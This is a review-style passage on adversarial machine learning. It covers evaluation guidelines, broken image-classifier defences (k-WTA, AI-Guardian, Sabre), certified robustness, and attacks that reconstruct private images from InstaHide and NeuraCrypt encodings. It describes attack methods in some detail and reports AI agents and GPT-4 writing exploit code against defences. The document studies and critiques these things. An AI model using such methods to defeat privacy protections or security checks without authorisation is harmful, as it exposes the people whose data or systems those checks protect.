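A stated threat model also limits what critics can count as a break. The guidelines give the example of a paper that claims robustness to changes with an L2 norm of at most 1.5. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value, while the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. If a critic fools the model by changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by slightly less than 0.1, the L∞ norm is below 0.1, but the L2 norm is about 5.5, far over the limit. Carlini and colleagues considered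 such a result useful, since it may show that the defence has little practical value, but it isn't a break, because the paper never claimed robustness to changes that large. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 has an L2 norm of 1, so the claim covers that change even if it is easy to see.

The guidelines follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. The defence may draw fresh random numbers for each image, but it may not rely on a fixed list of random numbers added to the model's output scores, because an attacker who knows the original scores can recover the list by subtraction. For example, if the model should return scores of 2 and 5 and the system returns 9 and 6, the secret numbers are 7 and 1.

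The guidelines also reject tests in which the attacker doesn't know that a defence is present. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in a 2017 study of ten detection methods to show that some of the methods failed even against it. Other researchers cited the study as a reason to test only against that attacker, and Carlini and Wagner later regretted not explicitly ruling this out.

Much of the document is a checklist of common mistakes. Carlini and colleagues warned against following it mechanically, because a worthless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences at the time failed at least one.

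### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack by their own designers. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen of these defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, choosing papers that illustrated different ideas. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below the published figures. The sample was not random, but they chose the papers before attacking the defences and reported every result, so they did not succeed on all thirteen by leaving out failures.

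One of the defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, which its designers intended to make the gradient useless. They reported 50.0% accuracy for a version that also used adversarial training, when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of an image to estimate the slope over a wider area, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives a network of this type more than 40% accuracy, so adding the defence made the model much weaker.

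Another defence added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the model's scores shifted too much. Its designers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until their scores matched those of an ordinary picture from a different class, while also making them resistant to noise. The defence caught none of the altered images.

In a third case, Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defence to withstand attack, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. It used a separate detector for each class, and the designers tested it by trying to fool the detectors for all the incorrect classes at once. An attacker needs to fool only one, so this test wasted much of the permitted change to the image. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

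These attacks used well-known techniques. The original tests had failed because the designers copied an attack that had worked on an earlier defence, stopped the search too soon, or gave the search a goal that didn't match what a real attacker would need. Tramèr and colleagues found no single attack that would have worked on all thirteen defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated.

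They sent their results to the designers of every defence before publishing. One team didn't reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. The designers had little to dispute because every defence paper had claimed white-box robustness under a numerical limit.

### Small changes and real attackers

A customer may learn little about real attacks from a claim about small changes, even if the claim is testable. Gilmer and colleagues made this objection in 2018 after surveying more than fifty papers on defences. Nearly all the papers assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only within a small limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and couldn't find one.

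Many papers mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. That attacker could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, and a safe car must cope with missing signs anyway. People who illegally stream boxing matches try to fool software that recognises copyrighted video, but they crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind the visible changes. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original picture to stay close to.

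Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the best defence then available for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence within its stated limit. When the researchers altered only the background, leaving every digit readable, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle required no knowledge of the model, and half the time it produced an error within six tries. Neither result is a break under the later guidelines, because both attacks exceeded the limit, but they would work for someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter.

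The simplest attack in the paper is to submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences increase the number of errors on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with his colleagues about how much this matters. He argued that an error attackers can reliably find and repeat is worse than an occasional mistake, and that the right balance between the two depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

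In reply, Carlini and colleagues, who again included Goodfellow, agreed that the usual threat model was "highly limited" but defended it as a useful exercise. They argued that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly also fail against realistic attackers. Goodfellow and others had originally proposed small changes as a toy problem, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 Gilmer and colleagues saw little sign of this, because the best methods trained the model directly on the permitted changes and did poorly on others.

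Later results partly bear them out. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defences, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 photographs with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary model labelled 74.4% correctly, while the accuracy of three models that resist small changes ranged from 22.0% to 38.8%. But fog is an unfavourable case, and adversarial training helps on average across the many kinds of damage in the same collection.

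In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) supported the objection after examining deployed systems with millions of users. Many of the weaknesses lay in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Most of the relevant attackers were not limited to tiny changes to the pixels that reached the model, and could not make such changes anyway. This also weakens the reply by Carlini and colleagues, which assumes that a realistic attacker can do everything the small-change attacker can. An attacker who holds up an object in front of a camera can't control every pixel the way someone uploading a file to a website can.

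### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no permitted change to a given image can alter the model's label. Suppose a model gives a photograph a score of 9 for "horse" and at most 4 for any other label, and its designers can prove that no permitted change moves any score by more than 2. In the worst case, "horse" falls to 7 and another label rises to 6, so the label remains "horse" under any attack that makes only permitted changes.

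The share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. The share still labelled correctly under an attack is an upper bound. If the first share is 40% and the best attack leaves 60% correct, robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. A designer who publishes only the upper bound may have to lower it when a better attack appears, but no attack can push robust accuracy below the lower bound if the proofs are correct.

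However, the proven limits are usually small. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where they were available, but noted that most methods worked only on networks built for the purpose, and that the best heuristic defences often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude better. They also pointed out that these proofs cover only particular images, so they fall short of what cryptographers mean by a proof of security. A developer can rerun the check on each new image, but it establishes only that the label is stable, and a stable label may still be wrong.

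Shadow Attack, by Amin Ghiasi and colleagues, exploits this. It makes smooth changes that exceed the certified limit but are hard to notice, and the model gives the altered image a wrong label with a valid certificate. The theorem covers only changes within the limit, so the attack doesn't refute it, although a survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), describes the attack as breaking certified defences. The attack is still a danger to anyone who takes a certificate as a sign that nobody has tampered with the image.

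### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench because more than 3,000 papers had left it unclear which defences worked. They rank models by accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also accept results from adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that no fixed attack suits every defence, so RobustBench generally admits only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't run an optimisation while classifying. It makes an exception for defences that have concrete proofs. These rules exclude most of the mechanisms that had misled testers in 2018, but may also exclude good defences that are hard to test.

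On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, an ordinary model on the leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The best entry from 2020 has 65.87%, and the leader, from 2024, has 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still listed the 2024 model first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranked another model first with 75.28%, but RobustBench's own software page lists that model at 73.10%. This difference of about two points is larger than the gap between first and second place on the page.

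In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a large network on 300 million synthetic images, producing the leading model of 2024. They then trained models of many sizes and extrapolated to predict how far this approach could go. The predicted accuracy levelled off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the best processors of the time.

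When they showed people the altered images that had fooled their model, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. In about 10% of cases, the changes had made the original label a poor description of the picture. The formula for worst-case loss is based on the assumption that a permitted change never alters the right answer, but at this limit it sometimes does. To score 100%, a model would have to keep labelling a picture "horse" when people no longer see one. The human study was small, so the 10% figure is rough, but the result suggests that even a precisely stated property can be slightly wrong.

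Robust models still make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 186 of them with undefended models and found that the ten most robust on CIFAR-10 mislabel about 6% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended model. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concluded that no defence yet combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale to large systems.

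Testing remains error-prone even with standard tools. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. One attack, a version of which is part of AutoAttack, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another because of details such as the number of restarts. A developer who used the second library could unknowingly publish an inflated robust accuracy.

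AI systems may eventually take over some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for 75 defences and asked them to produce images that defeated each one. The best agent succeeded against 21% of the 51 defences that used researchers' original code. In the conference version later that year (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a combination of agents reached 37% on that code and 87% on 24 defences rewritten for a teaching course to be easy to read. Tramèr and colleagues' view that nobody could automate adaptive attacks was therefore partly out of date by 2025.

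Carlini and colleagues drew the defences from 211 papers that linked to code. They spent a few hours on each and got the code running for only 46. Most failures came from outdated libraries and missing instructions, and the researchers did not conclude that the other papers were wrong. But anyone who wants to test those papers' claims may first have to rebuild the models.

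## Training on disguised images: InstaHide and NeuraCrypt, 2020 to 2021

By 2020, researchers who published a defence for an image classifier usually stated a numerical limit on the attacker, which gave critics a claim to test. That year a team at Princeton University published InstaHide, a method for keeping training images private, but did not state its privacy property as precisely. When an attack appeared, the team and the attackers disagreed about what it had broken.

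Several hospitals may want to train one model on all their scans without showing the scans to each other or to the company whose computers do the training. Cryptographic methods can train a model on encrypted data, but very slowly. Differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals about any one patient, but it usually lowers accuracy and, in its common form, doesn't hide the scans from whoever runs the training. *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed disguising the images and training an ordinary model on the disguised versions. Researchers call this approach instance encoding. *How to allow deep learning on your data without revealing your data* (2020), a set of slides by the same team, reported 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training and 72.0% for a differentially private method.

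### Mixing and sign flipping

The owner of the images disguises each one in four steps:

1. Scale every pixel value to lie between −1 and 1.
2. Pick a second private image, and k − 2 images from a large public collection.
3. Choose k random weights that add up to 1, and average the images with these weights, pixel by pixel. Mix the labels of the two private images using the same weights.
4. Flip the sign of each pixel value with probability one half.

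Suppose k is 4, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the four images have the values 0.6, −0.2, −0.8 and 0.4 at some pixel. The weighted average is 0.24 − 0.06 − 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.06, so the encoding contains either 0.06 or −0.06. If the private images show a cat and a truck, the label becomes "0.4 cat, 0.3 truck". Training goes through the data many times, and the owner makes a new encoding of every image for each pass.

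Huang and colleagues conjectured that extracting significant information about the private images takes time of order N^(k−2), where N is the number of public images. An attacker would need about that long to try every possible set of k − 2 public images. If N is 10 million, this is about 10^14 steps for k = 4 and 10^28 for k = 6. The conjecture drew on vector subset sum, the problem of finding which few vectors from a long list add up to a given total.

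Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, used a small example to show how little the sign flipping achieves. Multiplying the entries of [1, 3, −5, 7, −2] by the random signs [−1, 1, 1, −1, −1] gives [−1, 3, −5, −7, 2]. Anyone who sees this result can drop the signs to get the absolute values of the original entries, [1, 3, 5, 7, 2].

Publishing the flipped list reveals exactly as much about the original as publishing the absolute values would. Five coin flips can produce 32 lists, all equally likely, and they are the same 32 lists whichever signs the original numbers had. Someone who has only the absolute values, [1, 3, 5, 7, 2], can therefore flip signs at random and produce each of these lists with the same probability as the owner.

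Carlini thought the designers had included this step because it resembles a one-time pad, a cipher with perfect secrecy. Multiplying a message by random signs can work as a one-time pad if every entry in the message is 1 or −1, because the absolute values are then all 1 and reveal nothing about the message. The absolute values of a photograph still show much of the picture. When Carlini computed them for a picture of a cat, the cat was still clearly recognizable, so any privacy in InstaHide had to come from the mixing.

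### A scheme with no stated property

Carlini's main criticism was that the InstaHide team called its scheme private without defining what that meant. Critics therefore had to invent definitions themselves and show that the scheme did not meet them.

Two of the team's claims did sound precise. The first was that the encodings of different images are "indistinguishable", which in cryptography means that no attacker can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. The team supported this with a statistical test and a chart in which the distributions roughly overlapped. Carlini compared this to declaring a cipher secure because its output contains about as many ones as zeros. The second claim, which the team proved, was that finding the mixed images is hard in the worst case. Carlini accepted the theorem but considered it irrelevant, because it shows only that some collection of images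 would be hard to recover, and ordinary photographs may be easy.

Carlini went slightly too far in writing that InstaHide makes no refutable claims. Calling something "indistinguishable" in the cryptographic sense is a refutable claim. The conjecture about running time is also refutable, at least in part, since a nearly perfect copy of a photograph surely counts as significant information. But the team had never specified a result it would accept as a break of the scheme.

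### The challenge

The team also released a public challenge, by Carlini's account four months after they began presenting the scheme. The task was to recover 100 private images from 5,000 encodings made with k = 6, the strongest recommended setting. Each encoding contained two private images, so each private image went into about 100 encodings.

Unlike the paper, the challenge specified what the attacker received and what they had to produce. The designers had the original images, so they could check any answer and act as the verifier that Naor's challenges require. They asked for substantial recovery of a significant share of the images, which left borderline cases open to argument, but nobody could dispute a solution that recovered all 100 images.

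Carlini, Deng and colleagues produced such a solution in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020). They first took the absolute value of every pixel, since the signs carried no information. To find which encodings shared a private image, they trained a neural network on pairs of encodings they had made themselves, for which they knew the answer. It was right 91% of the time. They ran it on every pair of encodings in the challenge, which took ten minutes, and sorted the encodings into 100 groups. A second network, with 96% accuracy, compared each encoding with four members of a group at a time, and they used its scores to assign every encoding to two groups.

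The mixed labels revealed the weights. An attacker who sees the label "0.4 cat, 0.3 truck" knows that the cat picture had a weight of 0.4. Each encoding then provides one equation for each pixel. In the example above, 0.4 times one unknown value plus 0.3 times another, plus something from the public images, equals 0.06 or −0.06. The public images contribute noise that varies around zero, so it mostly cancels out over the hundred or so encodings that contain a given private image. Carlini and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the private images that fit these equations with the least noise left over. This method can't recover exact pixel values, but the recovered images looked nearly identical to the originals.

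A larger k makes InstaHide less secure against this attack, because an average of many public images behaves more like pure noise, which is easier to cancel. The designers had argued that a larger k would make InstaHide more secure.

According to Carlini, the attack took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, which anyone could rent for less than $20. Most of that time went into training the first network, which also worked on encodings of two other image collections. The running time doesn't grow with N, so the attack contradicts the conjecture when an owner releases many encodings of each image. On their slides, Huang and colleagues accepted that the attack suggests security based on subset sum does not hold in that case.

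Carlini and colleagues found a separate flaw in the software. The program chose its weights, images and signs with an ordinary random number generator not designed for security. Its entire output depended on a starting number, or seed, with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible values. Testing one seed took about 0.1 milliseconds, so testing them all took 120 hours of processor time, or a little over an hour on 100 processors. With the right seed, they could undo every sign flip and work out exactly which images the program had mixed. If the designers had published absolute values instead, nobody could have restored the signs.

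The designers could easily fix this flaw by using a better generator, and Carlini and colleagues didn't count it against the underlying method. But because only the designers had the original images, the attackers used the flaw to check their first set of reconstructions, comparing it with the more accurate set they obtained from the seed.

### What a useful encoding must reveal

Carlini and colleagues also proved limits that apply to any instance encoding. They defined privacy as a security game in which the attacker names two images with the same label. The challenger adds one of them to a dataset, encodes the dataset and gives the result to the attacker, who wins by guessing which image was added.

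If a scheme preserves enough information to train a model with at least 51% accuracy, some attacker can win this game slightly more often than by guessing. For a dataset of n images, the attacker's probability of winning exceeds one half by about 1/(3n) or more. To see why, imagine one dataset that labels cats 1 and dogs 0, and another that labels them the other way round. Anyone with an encoded dataset can train a model on it, show the model some cats and find out which labelling the owner used. The two encoded datasets must therefore differ detectably. Now turn one dataset into the other by exchanging one example at a time. The small differences along the way have to add up to the large one, so at least one exchange must have a detectable effect. (The full proof goes through a second labelling task, so that the exchanged images always share a label.)

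With 100 images, the guaranteed advantage is only about a third of a percentage point, and differentially private methods allow advantages of that size. So the theorem rules out the nearly perfect secrecy that cryptographers expect of a cipher, but not every weaker kind of privacy. The theorem also assumes that the labelling rule isn't available to the encoder in advance. If it were, the owner could publish the rule and keep all the images secret.

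Carlini and colleagues proved a stronger result for schemes that, like InstaHide, encode images separately from their labels. They assumed that models can predict labels from the encodings better than chance on many unrelated tasks, such as telling indoor scenes from outdoor ones. The attacker trains one model for each task and applies them all to a disguised image. Each prediction is unreliable, but together they can identify the original image. If the models are right 75% of the time and there are enough tasks, the attacker can recognise the right image about half the time while accepting a wrong one at most 1% of the time.

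An encoder built for a single task can avoid this result by replacing every image with its correct label. That encoder would be completely private, but building it requires already being able to label the images perfectly. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for a single task, either an attacker can distinguish some encodings or anybody can use the scheme to build an almost perfect classifier.

None of these theorems shows that an attacker can reconstruct an image, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged. To prove that, they would have had to define how closely a reconstruction must match the original. The theorems do not rule out the claim that nobody can recover a recognisable picture, so the case against InstaHide rests mainly on the reconstructions.

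### "Moderate security"

Sanjeev Arora, the senior member of the InstaHide team, replied in November 2020 that they had never intended it as a "mission-critical encryption like RSA", and that RSA has no proof of security either. He described InstaHide as a lightweight disguise that household devices could apply to large amounts of data, and said he knew of no other affordable way to do this. He argued that if recovering 100 small pictures took hours on Google's powerful computers, the attack was not yet cost-effective, and that moderate security might be enough for many applications.

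Arora also argued that the attack didn't apply to the most important settings. In federated learning, hospitals keep their data and share only gradients, the model adjustments computed from that data, so outsiders never see the encodings. A device that requests a label for one picture encodes it only once, so the attacker has nothing to group. An owner who did release encodings could train the model on public images first and then make only ten passes over the private ones, which still gave 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Arora knew of no differentially private training that had exceeded 75% on CIFAR-10, or reached even 10% on ImageNet, a much larger collection. He thought companies therefore added so little noise that the privacy guarantee meant almost nothing.

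Moderate security is a reasonable aim. Zhao Song, another member of the team, said in Schultz (2020), *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*, that what matters is how quickly someone can break a system and what happens then. But the team had made bolder claims. The abstract of a talk by Arora (2020), *Instance-Hiding Schemes for Private Distributed Learning*, described an encryption of the training data that "hides the information in it". The team also wrote on a slide that InstaHide "reveals nothing" about the data, and a footnote likened its guarantee to the security of e-commerce. Carlini accused the team of moving the goalposts. On slides from 2021, Huang and colleagues wrote that InstaHide clearly doesn't hide the fact that a picture shows a dog, and that they hoped it hid most or enough of the rest. This claim was more modest, but a critic still couldn't test it.

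A claim of moderate security becomes testable if it includes a price. The team could have claimed, for example, that nobody could recover recognisable copies of the 100 images for less than $10,000, and Carlini's $20 attack would have refuted it. Larger collections cost more to attack. Huang and colleagues estimated that attacking 50,000 private images would take over 2,000 hours on a graphics processor. At Carlini's hourly rate, that would cost about $3,300, or seven cents an image, which would hardly deter someone who wanted 50,000 medical scans. However, the team calculated that the running time grows with the cube of the number of images, so ten times as many images would take a thousand times as long.

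Arora was right that the attack didn't cover federated learning. The team had argued that an attacker who sees the encodings can compute the gradients, and so learns at least as much as one who sees only the gradients. Secure encodings would therefore make the federated version secure. Breaking the encodings removed this argument but didn't show that the federated version was insecure. An attacker might be able to recover the encodings from the gradients and then apply the reconstruction. Other researchers had already recovered ordinary training images from gradients. In 2021 Huang, Arora and others tested such attacks on several defences, including a version of InstaHide, and found that combining defences made the attacks less effective.

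Carlini and colleagues found an attack on single encodings in a small experiment with k = 4. They mixed each of 100 private images with three images from a public set of 9,900, and gave the attacker the whole public set. The missing signs were estimated by a neural network like those used to colour black-and-white photographs. The attacker then found the public image most similar to the mixture, subtracted a quarter of it, and repeated this until three had been removed. This identified all three public images in 69% of cases, and when the signs were accurate it left a nearly perfect copy of the private image. The search takes time proportional to N, whereas under the conjecture an attack with k = 4 should need N². The result disproves any general claim that a single encoding is safe, but InstaHide's designers recommended far larger public collections and randomly cropped images, which would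 make the search harder.

Arora's point about accuracy was strong in 2020 but weaker by 2022, when Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with differential privacy at ε = 8. They also reached 83.8% on ImageNet at ε = 0.5, with a model pretrained on a large collection of other images. Regardless of these results, higher accuracy can't make up for a missing guarantee. A hospital that compares 90% accuracy under InstaHide with 72% under differential privacy also needs to know what each method protects.

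After the attack, Huang and colleagues proposed a new conjecture that the computing resources needed to recover the private images grow faster than the cube of the number of images. This is easier to test than "moderate security", because a successful attack whose running time grew only with the square of that number would refute it. But the conjecture still doesn't define what counts as recovery, and cubic growth is weak protection by the standards of cryptography.

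In early December 2020, about a month after the attack, InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize. According to Schultz, the award was worth $50,000 and the competition drew 208 proposals. Carlini called the decision a grave error, although he praised the first author's careful experiments and code. He complained that the team had not withdrawn its entry. Two days later he added a correction saying that the team had told the prize committee about the attack and that the committee had made the award with full knowledge of it.

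### NeuraCrypt's matching game

In June 2021 Adam Yala and colleagues published *NeuraCrypt* (2021), another instance encoding, designed to let hospitals release X-rays for anyone to train on. The hospital creates a neural network with random weights, which it keeps secret and uses as the key for the whole collection. It cuts each X-ray into patches and runs every patch through the network, which also mixes in a random vector marking the patch's position. The hospital then shuffles the patches, in a new order for each image.

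Yala and colleagues did publish a definition of privacy. They described an ideal encoding that uses a secret random rule to replace each image with another that has the same label, so that one X-ray showing pneumonia becomes a different X-ray showing pneumonia. An attacker who knows two X-rays with the same label and sees the encoding of one can only guess which it was. But as Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, pointed out, this definition applied to the ideal encoding, and the paper didn't define what the actual network was supposed to protect. The closest thing to such a definition was a public challenge with a written game:

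1. Alice and Bob both have the same collection of images and know how the encoders work.
2. Alice secretly picks a random encoder, encodes a selection of the images and shuffles the results.
3. Bob receives the selected originals and the shuffled encodings, and tries to match them up.
4. Bob's score is the number of correct matches.

If the encoding is secure, Bob can do no better than guess. With n images, each guess is right with probability 1/n, so his expected score is n × 1/n = 1 for any n. The probability of getting at least s matches by luck is at most about 1/s!, which is less than one in three million for ten matches.

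Carlini and colleagues correctly matched all 14,643 of the challenge's chest X-rays in under six hours on one machine. They had developed the attack on other images before the challenge came out.

The researchers who attacked NeuraCrypt generated random encoders of their own and trained networks to recognise whether an encoded patch came from a particular original patch. The networks were up to 80% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Combining the evidence from all the patches in an image raised accuracy to over 95%. That still matched only a few per cent of the images correctly, because every encoding has thousands of wrong candidates. Even a test that was 99% accurate would wrongly accept about 100 of 10,000 originals for each encoding.

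However, the position vectors made encoded patches from the same position in different images resemble each other. Carlini and colleagues used this resemblance to undo the shuffling, compare images patch by patch, and match about half of them. They solved the challenge by repeating these steps. They could also use the matches to train a copy of Alice's secret network, which has about 30 million parameters. Each image and its encoding provide about half a million known values, so about 60 correct pairs are enough. An attacker with that copy can also match any images Alice encodes later.

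### The designers' reply

Yala and colleagues agreed that the attack had solved this challenge and that their current design was insecure in that setting. But they described the challenge as a simplified intermediate step, because in practice an attacker who already had all the original X-rays would have no reason to attack the encodings. Their main challenge, which remained unsolved, gives the attacker the encoded X-rays and a separate collection of similar X-rays. They also stressed that they had never extended their theorem about the ideal encoding to the actual network.

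Carlini and colleagues replied that an encoding that met the published definition would have withstood the matching game. Cryptographers routinely assume that an attacker knows the candidate messages, and usually let the attacker choose them. An attacker may also have a reason to match images to encodings. A hospital that releases encodings for training has to release the diagnoses too, so anyone who has a patient's X-ray and can match it to its encoding learns the diagnosis. Still, the designers had a point about realism, because few attackers would have every original. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't attack encodings without any originals, and that for now NeuraCrypt was safe when a hospital released nothing else. They still advised against using it, since a published dataset has to remain private for decades and a later attack would expose all of it.

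The two sides also disagreed about whether the unsolved challenge was a good test. Carlini and colleagues argued that a worthless scheme could pass it, because an attacker had to recover the secret encoder, and a scheme could keep its encoder hidden while publishing the raw images. Yala and colleagues replied that such a scheme would fail, because an attacker could also win by identifying the original images. Their reply holds if the rules allow both ways of winning, so this part of the dispute was about the wording of the rules.

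Carlini and colleagues also proved that nobody could use the ideal encoding to learn a task they had not already solved. Under the ideal encoding, encoding one healthy X-ray many times with fresh keys produces the same range of outputs as encoding all healthy X-rays. Someone with one healthy and one diseased X-ray could therefore generate unlimited training examples, train a model on them, and use it to diagnose new X-rays almost perfectly once they were encoded. The encoder would have to contain the diagnostic rule already, so a hospital that could build one wouldn't need to train a model.

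In 2022 several of NeuraCrypt's designers proposed a successor, Syfer, which combines random layers with trained ones. They measured its privacy by the number of guesses an attacker needs to re-identify a single image. Experiments can test this property, but the designers' figures came from an attack they had trained themselves, and a better attack might need fewer guesses.

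## Defences that change after they are broken, 2020 to 2026

NeuraCrypt's successor had its own name and its own measure of privacy, which kept its claim distinct from NeuraCrypt's. InstaHide kept its name, but its designers began to speak of "moderate security". Designers must be free to repair a defence, but if they can change it after every attack and keep the original claim, no attack can refute that claim.

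### Ad hoc and progressive changes

Popper had considered the same problem in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. A scientist can save any theory from an awkward observation by adding an assumption. Popper proposed to allow only assumptions that make the theory easier to refute, and objected to the others as ad hoc. An acceptable assumption led to the discovery of Neptune. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and calculated where that planet had to be. In 1846 observers in Berlin looked there and found it.

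In his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos imagined an astronomer who defends Newton's theory by proposing a hidden planet. When nobody finds the planet, he suggests that a cloud of dust conceals it, and when a satellite finds no cloud, he blames a magnetic field. Each assumption is testable, but no failed test counts against Newton's theory. Lakatos therefore judged theories as a series rather than one at a time. A series is progressive if each version predicts something that the previous one did not, and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if each version only accounts for the latest failure.

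When designers change a defence, the equivalent of a new prediction is resistance to attacks they had not seen when they made the change. Adversarial training has a progressive record by this standard, because it withstood the new attacks of 2018 and its robust accuracy has risen since. Narrowing a claim after an attack is a loss by Popper's standard, even when the designers acknowledge it, because the narrower claim rules out fewer results.

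### AI-Guardian's secret

AI-Guardian, which Hong Zhu, Shengzhi Zhang and Kai Chen presented at the security conference IEEE S&P in 2023, relies on a secret. Its designers train an image classifier to give correct labels for ordinary pictures, but to swap the labels in a fixed way when a certain pattern covers part of the picture. It might then call every 3 an 8. The server adds the pattern to each incoming picture, runs the classifier and translates the answer back:

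g(x) = P⁻¹(f(t(x))).

Here f is the classifier, t adds the pattern, P swaps the labels and P⁻¹ reverses the swap. The designers hoped that a picture altered to fool f alone would no longer fool it once the server added the pattern.

The designers assumed an attacker who knows f completely and can query the defended system and read its scores, but does not know t or P. They argued that attackers would "need to hack the server" to get the pattern. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, refuted this by recovering every part of the secret using only the access the designers had allowed. Each step worked on all 100 models he tested, which had different secrets. The whole procedure needed fewer than 800 queries for small images of handwritten digits. On the designers' own models, robustness fell from a claimed 98% to 8%. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code under his direction.

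The 2019 guidelines allow a defence to keep a secret only if attackers can't extract it by querying, and the AI-Guardian paper had not tested this. The paper also never defined the set of possible patterns, and advised users to "try different patterns". A cipher's designer specifies exactly how to generate a key. Without such a procedure, defenders may dismiss a successful attack on one pattern by saying that the pattern was a poor choice.

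AI-Guardian's designers, by contrast, gave Carlini their code, commented on his drafts and acknowledged that the attack worked. Their remaining claim was that the defence may help against an attacker who doesn't know the secret, which is of little use when attackers can recover the secret from the system. The attack relied on numerical scores, so the designers could still have claimed security against attackers who see only the final label, but they would have had to test that claim separately.

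### Sabre's four versions

In 2024 the same conference accepted Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras that filters supposed noise out of an input before a network classifies it. They reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against Sabre 11% of the time when the attacker could change each pixel by 8 steps out of 255, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence.

Some of the paper's figures were impossible. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, pointed to a reported accuracy of over 60% on handwritten digits when an attacker may change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.5. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess among ten digits. The designers accepted the theory but replied that it did not guarantee any attack method would find such changes.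 Robust accuracy covers every permitted change, however, so on their reading the figure only shows how the defence performed against the attacks they had tried.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, then attacked the defence's code. The designers released four versions, and he broke each by changing one line or setting.

| Version | Change to the defence | The designers' account | Outcome of the attack |
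|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The release was incomplete | 0% accuracy on digits and CIFAR-10 |
| 2, by March 2024 | Rounds pixel values first | Rounding was always part of Sabre | 0% on CIFAR-10, 79% on digits |
| 3, late May 2024 | Rounds in a different way, among some 300 changed lines | This completes the fix for CIFAR-10 | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| 4, 4 June 2024 | No longer rounds | This matches the original experiments | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

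Sabre's 79% for digits was worse than the result reported for rounding alone. Attackers succeeded 21% of the time against rounding with Sabre added, whereas other researchers had reported in 2017 that they succeeded 13% of the time against rounding alone.

Carlini objected to the omission of rounding from the paper, not to the correction of mistakes, which are common in research code. The designers said that rounding was not fundamental to the method and that space had been short. But if Sabre fails without rounding, the paper left out something essential, and if rounding is unimportant, its absence can't explain why the first version failed. With the fourth version, the designers had contradicted themselves about whether their experiments used rounding. Carlini also found that this version scored 100% under the designers' own test attack, where the paper had reported 93%, so it was probably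 not the code that produced the published results.

The designers also reinterpreted the paper's claims. The paper had described Sabre as almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. They later said that "adaptive attack" meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input, and that designing attacks against Sabre itself was outside the paper's scope. In correspondence they said that Sabre was meant to resist only the attacks in the paper. Hundreds of defences already resist the attacks in their own papers, as Carlini remarked, and a real attacker can use others.

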